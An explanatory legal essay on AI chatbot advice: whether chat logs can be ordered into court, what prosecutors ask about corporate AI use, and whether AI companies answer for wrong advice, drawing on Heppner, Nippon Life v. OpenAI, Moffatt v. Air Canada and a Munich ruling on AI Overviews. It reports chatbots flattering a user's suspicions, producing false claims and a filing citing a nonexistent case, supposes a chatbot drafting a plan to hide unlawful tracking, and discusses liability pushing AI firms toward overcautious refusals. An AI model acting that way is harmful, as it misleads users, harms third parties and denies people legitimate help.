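A firm may have to show its chats to a court even if it does not want to. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) considered about 31 documents recording conversations between Claude and Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors had accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence and later shared them with his lawyers. The FBI seized the documents when it searched his home.

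Heppner claimed *attorney-client privilege*, which protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff rejected the claim because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' conversations and disclose them to others, including regulators. Heppner had also used Claude on his own initiative, not at his lawyers' direction, and Claude disclaimed giving legal advice. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged. Rakoff added that even if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he would have given up the privilege by doing so.

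Rakoff also denied *work product* protection, which covers material prepared for litigation, because Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them. The result might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude. Rakoff wrote that Claude might then arguably have functioned like a professional working as their agent.

Other courts have protected AI chats as work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so using one does not disclose the material to an opponent (Akin Gump, *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI*). In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) reached a similar result in Colorado. In *Assini v Hayward*, Justice Rhonda Fischer (2026) found that reasoning persuasive and quashed a subpoena that would have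 made OpenAI hand over a defendant's chats.

The litigants in those three cases represented themselves. In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, a Texas court extended the protection to a company with lawyers. The judge read the ChatGPT conversations privately before ruling, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) report in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* that the company still had to hand over pages that were not genuine work product and identify every document from the other side that it had shared with ChatGPT. They regard *Heppner* as an outlier that depended on its particular facts.

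The disagreement matters less for compliance advice. The work-product rulings protect preparation for litigation, and Fischer noted that New York's rule covers only material prepared solely for litigation. A manager who asks whether a planned app is lawful is usually not preparing for a lawsuit, so an American court following either line of rulings would probably order the firm to produce the chat if it was relevant. If a technician later threatened to sue, the manager's chats about how to respond might be protected in Texas, but the original question, asked while the company could still have changed the app, would not be.

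### What a log can prove

A chat log that a firm keeps to show good faith may also show what the firm knew. The first two entries below are from the repair company's chat, and the others are examples of what a longer log might contain.

| Entry in the log | What the company could argue | What a regulator could argue |
|---|---|---|
| The manager asks about tracking "during working hours" | It sought advice before building the app | It left out the evening logs |
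| The model replies that such tracking is generally allowed | It believed the plan was lawful | The reply did not cover what the app does |
| The model warns that staff must be free to refuse consent | It received balanced advice | It knew that signed forms might not be enough |
| The manager asks again without mentioning dismissals | It was clarifying the question | It was looking for a different answer |

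A log would help the company most if it contained a full description of the app, a clear answer that the app was lawful, and evidence that someone had checked the answer and followed its conditions. The company might still have broken the law, but it would be hard to call the breach deliberate. The most damaging log would contain a correct warning followed by a plan to get around it, which is roughly what the court found in Krafton's case.

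Different records of the same decision can also conflict. In August 2026 a Delaware court compared a company's official board minutes with AI-generated transcripts of the same meetings. Sidley Austin's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don't Match* (2026) notes that a transcript may add context missing from the minutes, and that the two may emphasize the reasons for a decision differently. The repair company's records could conflict in a similar way if its file described the app as a safety measure while the chat focused on whom to dismiss.

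### What American prosecutors ask

U.S. prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it and what penalty to seek. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* lists questions they may ask, and the September 2024 version added several about the AI a company uses, both in its business and for compliance. Prosecutors may ask what controls ensure that a system is reliable and used only for its intended purpose, how the company trains its staff to use it, and "What baseline of human decision-making is used to assess AI?"

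Saying that the chatbot approved a practice answers none of these questions. A firm could give a better answer if it had planted false replies to see how many its reviewers caught. The department also allows prosecutors to give credit for a good programme that failed to prevent a particular violation. A well-supervised AI adviser that made one mistake could therefore count in a company's favour, although the mistaken answer would not be a defence in itself.

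On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors in a memo to consider whether a company can use its records to give a reliable account of how it used AI. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that this account includes human instructions, decisions and warnings as well as what the system did. The memo mentions "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the AI company does not store prompts and answers. It creates no new legal obligations and does not require any particular method of record-keeping.

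A company may have a good reason for such an arrangement, such as protecting customers' data. But if it also keeps no copy of its own, it may be unable to show that it asked in good faith. Deleting chats after a dispute begins is much worse, because a court may infer that the deleted messages were damaging.

### Accountability and objections inside the firm

An AI answer rarely works as a legal defence, and the log may give a regulator evidence that an unrecorded conversation would not have left. Krafton's executive would probably have been harder to hold to account if he had planned the takeover without ChatGPT. This is good reason to doubt the second part of the laundering argument's last premise, which is that an AI answer silences objections or makes it harder to hold anyone to account.

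But even if the AI's answer fails as a defence, it can let the practice continue for years before anyone challenges it. The engineers at the repair company have probably never heard of *Schenker*, so the strict ruling gives them no reason to question a paragraph marked "legal". A court or regulator can correct this only if someone complains or an inspector happens to look, and the technicians may not know about the evening logs. By then the company may already have dismissed people because of the logs.

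The AI's answer may also help the firm when a regulator does investigate, because it could make a deliberate breach look careless. The fine may then be smaller, or the authority may settle for a reprimand. A firm that asked honestly deserves some credit, and regulators would discourage useful questions if they gave none. An authority could avoid rewarding answer-shopping as well by giving credit only when the firm produces the whole log and shows that its question described the practice accurately.

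The legal part of the premise therefore seems weak, apart from its possible effect on penalties. The part about objections is more plausible, but it rests mainly on reasoning and on studies of people who read advice on their own. Nobody seems to have measured how often employees drop an objection because an AI system has approved a plan. A firm can reduce the risk by recording next to each AI answer who checked it and which facts they confirmed. An engineer who knows about the evening logs can then see that nobody considered them.

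## Whether the AI company answers for bad advice

The repair company will struggle to defend itself by blaming the chatbot, but it might try to recover its losses from the AI company. Suppose the chatbot wrongly cleared the tracking app, and the data-protection authority then fined the repair company EUR 40,000. The company also spent EUR 15,000 on lawyers and on rebuilding the app. The app had tracked the technicians all the way home every evening for a year, and one of them lost their job because of its scores.

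No court seems to have made an AI company pay for wrong compliance advice. The nearest cases concern a disability insurer, an airline, a "robot lawyer", a website tool and a search engine, and each is relevant to only part of the question.

### Practising law without a licence

American states generally forbid practising law without a licence. In a case pending in Chicago, an insurer argues that OpenAI broke this rule in Illinois.

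Graciela Dela Torre settled a claim for disability benefits in January 2024 and agreed never to pursue it again. The insurer's complaint, Nippon Life (2026), alleges that a year later her lawyer explained why the case could not be reopened, and she asked ChatGPT whether the lawyer was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and had ChatGPT draft a motion to reopen the case, which the court denied. She then pursued the insurer in a second lawsuit, where she had filed 44 motions and similar requests by March 2026. One of her filings cited a decision that, according to Nippon Life, does not exist.

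Nippon Life sued OpenAI on 4 March 2026 for practising law without a licence, inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, and aiding her abuse of the courts. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal expertise to apply (RTÉ, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*). It added that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool. Nippon Life replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which is responsible for its tool. The motion was still pending on 9 October, when *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reviewed the dispute.

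Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's help to people without lawyers while describing it as a mere predictor of words. The two positions are easier to reconcile than Kalish suggests, since a legal textbook can also help people without knowing or intending anything. But OpenAI's argument about knowledge is stronger against the claim that it induced a breach of contract, which requires intent, than against a licensing law, which mainly concerns the service a business provides.

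Nippon Life relies on an Illinois law from the 1800s that bars unlicensed people from practising law. Kalish considers the natural fit to be a 1917 Illinois act that bans corporations from providing legal services to customers. If Nippon Life loses, someone could still sue under the 1917 act.

An Illinois employer could argue that a chatbot's answer about tracking staff was legal advice, because the state's courts define the practice of law to include "all advice to clients" on legal matters. But the ban on unlicensed practice is poorly suited to addressing the harm from bad advice, because it applies even when the advice is correct. A chatbot that correctly told the employer to stop logging staff activity in the evening would also break the rule.

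EU countries differ on who may give legal advice. Sweden lets anyone do it. Germany restricts it, but its Federal Court of Justice held in 2021 that a program that assembled contracts from users' answers needed no licence, because it did not examine an individual case. A chatbot that answers a question about a particular company's vans comes closer to examining an individual case.

A New York bill, S7263, would go further than the Illinois statutes. PYMNTS describes it as barring chatbots from giving "substantive" medical or legal responses, and *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* notes that it would let users sue. As introduced, the bill would not let a company avoid liability merely by telling users they were talking to a machine.

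### Negligent advice

A claim for *negligent misstatement* fits wrong advice better, because it depends on the advice being wrong. The best-known example involving a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and later applied for the reduction, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

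British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, required Moffatt to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

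The decision does not bind other courts, and it gives the repair company only limited help. Air Canada was describing its own fares to its own customer and could easily have checked the answer. An AI company that offers a general chatbot has made no promise about Europe's employment rules and does not know what the manager's app does. The tribunal also held the airline liable, not its software supplier. By the same logic, a business that sells a "GDPR assistant" built on another company's model would be a more obvious defendant than the model's maker, and would find it harder to deny that it owed its customers a duty of care.

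The repair company would also have trouble proving that the answer caused its loss. The manager never mentioned the evening logs or the dismissals, so the AI company could argue that the chatbot had answered a different question. The repair company's best reply would be that a competent adviser would have asked about those facts.

Even a successful claim might not cover the fine. In *Safeway Stores v Twigger* (2010), the English Court of Appeal stopped a supermarket company from recovering a competition penalty from the directors and employees it blamed, because the penalty was for the company's own wrongdoing. Courts elsewhere may disagree, but if they followed this reasoning, the repair company could recover at most the EUR 15,000 it spent on lawyers and the app.

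### When an answer counts as the company's own statement

AI companies can also argue that a model's output is not their statement. Munich's regional court rejected this argument on 28 May in LG München I (2026), a judgment about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results.

Two related publishers found that searching Google for one of them with the German word for "scam", which autocomplete suggested, produced an AI overview that began with "yes". The overview accused the publishers of dubious practices such as luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. It had apparently confused them with other businesses. The first source it listed, a law firm's warning about other companies, did not mention the publishers.

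The court treated the overview as Google's own statement for three main reasons:

1. Google's AI had summarized and organized the material in its own words, going beyond a list of links.
2. The overview contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
3. If Google were not responsible, the publishers would often have nobody to sue, because the owners of those pages had never made the false claims.

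Google replied that sensible users know they must check AI answers against the links. The court held that the chance to disprove a statement does not generally free its author from liability. It added that the overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

The judgment is a preliminary injunction that forbids Google to repeat most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to EUR 250,000 for each breach. It awards no damages, and this kind of order does not require proof of fault. Google said it would appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026). On 1 June a Berlin court reached a different view in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the German law firm Grünecker, reports that the Berlin court regarded the summaries as processed information from other websites and declined to treat them as Google's own commercial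 communication.

The Munich reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to the manager's chatbot, which cited no sources in its answer. It would help the repair company show that the AI company made the statement, but not that the AI company owed the manager a duty of care. The publishers were complaining about false statements about themselves, while the manager was given a wrong account of the law.

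### Deceptive advertising

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against two companies that advertised automated help with legal compliance. Both cases depended on what the companies had promised their customers.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", and at one point charged $49.99 a month for its small-business plan. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that DoNotPay offered to check a business's website for hundreds of violations of federal and state law using only the customer's email address, and warned that undetected violations could cost $125,000 in legal fees, but that the tool could not perform the check. It also alleges that DoNotPay had not hired lawyers to test its legal features and that its employees had not tested the quality of most of them. The site attributed praise to the *Los Angeles Times* that came from a high-school student's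 opinion piece on a platform for young people.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 required it to pay $193,000. The company may not claim that its service works like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence from objective tests by qualified people. It also may not misrepresent how well the service can check a website "or any other Document" for violations of federal and state law. That wording would cover a false claim that the service can detect violations of American law in an impact assessment. The order still lets DoNotPay offer legal help if it describes the help honestly.

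The harm in the accessiBe case is closer to the technicians'. AccessiBe sold a plug-in, accessWidget, that was supposed to make websites usable by people with disabilities. The law firm Fredrikson quotes an advertisement promising every business compliance with American disability law and international accessibility guidelines "in 48 hours for only $490 per year". The FTC alleged that on some sites the plug-in failed to fix basic elements such as menus, headings and images. A business could therefore believe it had complied while blind visitors still couldn't use its site. The FTC's final order, announced in 2025, requires accessiBe to pay $1 million and restricts its claims that automated products can make any website meet the guidelines.

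These orders would help the repair company only if the AI company had advertised something similar, such as a tool that reliably tells employers whether their monitoring is lawful. A wrong answer from a chatbot that was never advertised as a legal adviser is not deceptive advertising. The manager could not sue under the FTC Act, which only the FTC can enforce. EU rules on misleading advertising protect businesses as well as consumers, but national law largely determines what a misled business can recover.

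### Product liability

Under product liability law, a manufacturer can owe compensation for harm from a defective product even if nobody proves the manufacturer was careless. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that *Nippon Life* is really a product liability case, because OpenAI marketed a capability without building in safeguards for its legal use.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and AI systems put on the market after 9 December 2026. But the repair company could not claim under it, because only individuals can. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data they do not use professionally. According to the directive's preamble, purely financial loss and infringements of privacy do not by themselves create liability.

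If a technician became clinically depressed after a year of being tracked in the evenings, the directive would cover that type of harm. The technician would still have to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the illness, although the employer had decided to build the app and run it at night.

It is also disputed whether a chatbot's wrong advice can be a product defect, and the EU's Court of Justice has not settled the question. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), which concerned the earlier directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours when it should have written minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured. The Court held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble repeats that information is not a product. An AI company could argue that its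 chatbot's answer is like the horseradish column. A claimant could reply that the chatbot is software, which the new directive covers, and that its wrong answers result from how the software works.

American law also generally limits product liability to physical injury and property damage. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a claim of physical injury, in which a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Wrong advice about location data rarely causes physical injury.

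In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in claims about AI. Anyone seeking compensation for purely financial loss therefore has to rely on contracts and national law.

### Disclaimers and usage policies

A disclaimer can defeat one claim and be almost irrelevant to another:

| Claim | Likely effect of a disclaimer |
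|---|---|
| Practising law without a licence | Small if the service really gives individual advice, because the law protects the public as well as the customer |
| Negligent advice | Potentially decisive, because it makes it harder to show that the company accepted responsibility or that the user reasonably relied on the answer |
| Responsibility for one's own statements | Uncertain; the Munich court noted that the overview gave no hint that it might be unreliable |
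| Deceptive advertising | Small if the main advertisement makes a false promise and the small print withdraws it |
| Product liability in the EU | None, because a company cannot exclude this liability by contract |

A disclaimer can protect an adviser from liability for careless advice. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the leading English case on negligent advice, an advertising agency lost money after a bank vouched for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords accepted that a careless statement could make its author liable for financial loss, but the bank won because it had given its opinion "without responsibility".

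OpenAI's terms are similar. According to RTÉ, the company told the court in Chicago that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's content as a substitute for professional advice. AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation* reports that OpenAI's usage policy also prohibits tailored legal advice unless a licensed professional is involved. The manager arguably broke that policy by asking about the app without a lawyer, but the chatbot still answered.

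In its complaint, Nippon Life dates OpenAI's ban on tailored legal advice to 29 October 2025, months after Dela Torre's first motion, and treats the delay as evidence of OpenAI's complicity. But OpenAI's policies had restricted such advice since 2023, at least for businesses that built services on its models, so the change may have been smaller than Nippon Life suggests. *Designed to Cross* makes the more serious criticism that a ban in the terms shifts the blame to users without changing the system.

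Other companies have similar rules. The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 treats legal guidance as a high-risk use. A business that uses Anthropic's models to give consumers such guidance must have a qualified professional review it and must disclose that it uses AI. Google has told users of its generative AI services not to rely on them for legal advice.

These terms give fair warning to a manager who reads them, but the model's answers can weaken that warning. If a chatbot replies that tracking is generally allowed and offers to draft the notice, a court might reasonably ask whether a sentence in the terms outweighs what the chatbot told the user. National rules on unfair contract terms may also limit how much liability a company can exclude, though they usually protect consumers more than businesses.

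### What the technicians could claim

The technicians never agreed to the AI company's terms, so those terms cannot take away their rights. Their difficulty is finding a claim to bring against the company.

The technicians could not easily sue for negligent advice because they neither received the chatbot's answer nor relied on it. The Munich judgment would help them only if the chatbot had said something false about them, not just about the law on tracking. If the manager had uploaded the scores and the chatbot had wrongly accused a named technician of faking hours, that technician might have a claim like the publishers'.

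Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation from those responsible for processing their data or those who process it on another's behalf. The repair company collected and used the technicians' locations, so their claim is against their employer. The AI company would come within Article 82 if the manager had pasted the location logs into the chat, and then only for its own handling of them, not for the tracking.

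Nippon Life's case may show whether someone can sue over a chatbot's advice to another person. The insurer, like the technicians, never used the chatbot. It argues that OpenAI knew about the settlement because Dela Torre had described it to ChatGPT. If a court accepted this, technicians could argue that an AI company knew about their employer's plan because a manager had described it. But the argument would fail for the repair company's technicians, because their manager left out the facts that made the app unlawful.

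Their case would be stronger if the log resembled Krafton's and showed that the manager had revealed the evening tracking, and that the chatbot had warned it was unlawful and then drafted a plan to keep it secret. The AI company could then no longer say that its system had received an innocent question. It would probably still argue that the company itself knew nothing and owed strangers no protection. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports a similar defence in a much graver case, where OpenAI argues that it could not have known what a user planned and had no duty to warn.

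On the original facts, the technicians probably have no claim against the AI company. They could still be compensated, because their employer is liable and may be able to pay, but the AI company would pay nothing for their loss of privacy.

### Whether liability would do more good than harm

Supporters of liability argue that this gives AI companies too little reason to be careful. A small firm cannot test a model on thousands of legal questions or change how it responds when facts are missing, but the AI company can. If the company had to pay for some of the harm, it would have a reason to make the chatbot ask where the vans go at night. Liability could also compensate people whose employer has gone bankrupt. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) adds that licensing exists partly to protect the public from abuse and fraud, which is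 also a concern when the adviser is a machine.

The main objection is that AI companies might stop answering legal questions. People without lawyers would lose the most, and many of them already use AI. Kalish cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in more than 18% of court filings by people representing themselves. Some of those filings are surely as bad as Dela Torre's, but others may come from people with good claims who could not otherwise have presented them.

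A company might refuse to answer even when its answers do more good than harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that one answer in 1,000 wrongly clears a practice and causes EUR 5,000 of harm, while each of the other 999 saves the person asking EUR 20. The 1,000 answers bring about EUR 20,000 of benefit and EUR 5,000 of harm. If the AI company had to pay for all the harm, each answer would cost it EUR 5 on average, so a company that earned a few cents per answer would have to raise its price or stop answering. At one error in 100, however, the harm would be EUR 50,000 and the benefit still about EUR 20,000, so refusing would be better. With these figures, the break-even point is about one error in 250.

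Liability could also distort the answers that the AI system still gives. A firm that loses money after being wrongly told that a practice is permitted can see the loss and has a reason to sue. If it instead drops a lawful fraud check after being wrongly told that the check is prohibited, it may never discover the mistake. A cautious AI company would therefore lean towards answering "prohibited", which would protect the technicians but could deprive others of useful and lawful services.

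Making liability depend on whether the AI company took reasonable care would avoid some of these problems. The company could be liable if it sold a tool for compliance advice without testing it properly, or if its chatbot told a firm that a practice was permitted without asking for an obviously necessary fact. Deciding how much testing is enough would be difficult and expensive, but courts already make such judgments about human professionals. A ban on all substantive legal answers is simpler to enforce, but it would treat a well-tested tool the same as DoNotPay's website check.

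Grünecker favours focusing on how companies respond to complaints. The Munich court likewise considered whether a duty to check an AI Overview might arise only after someone reports it. Such a rule could work for search results, because the people described in them can look them up. It would do little for the technicians, who cannot report an error in a private chat they do not know exists.
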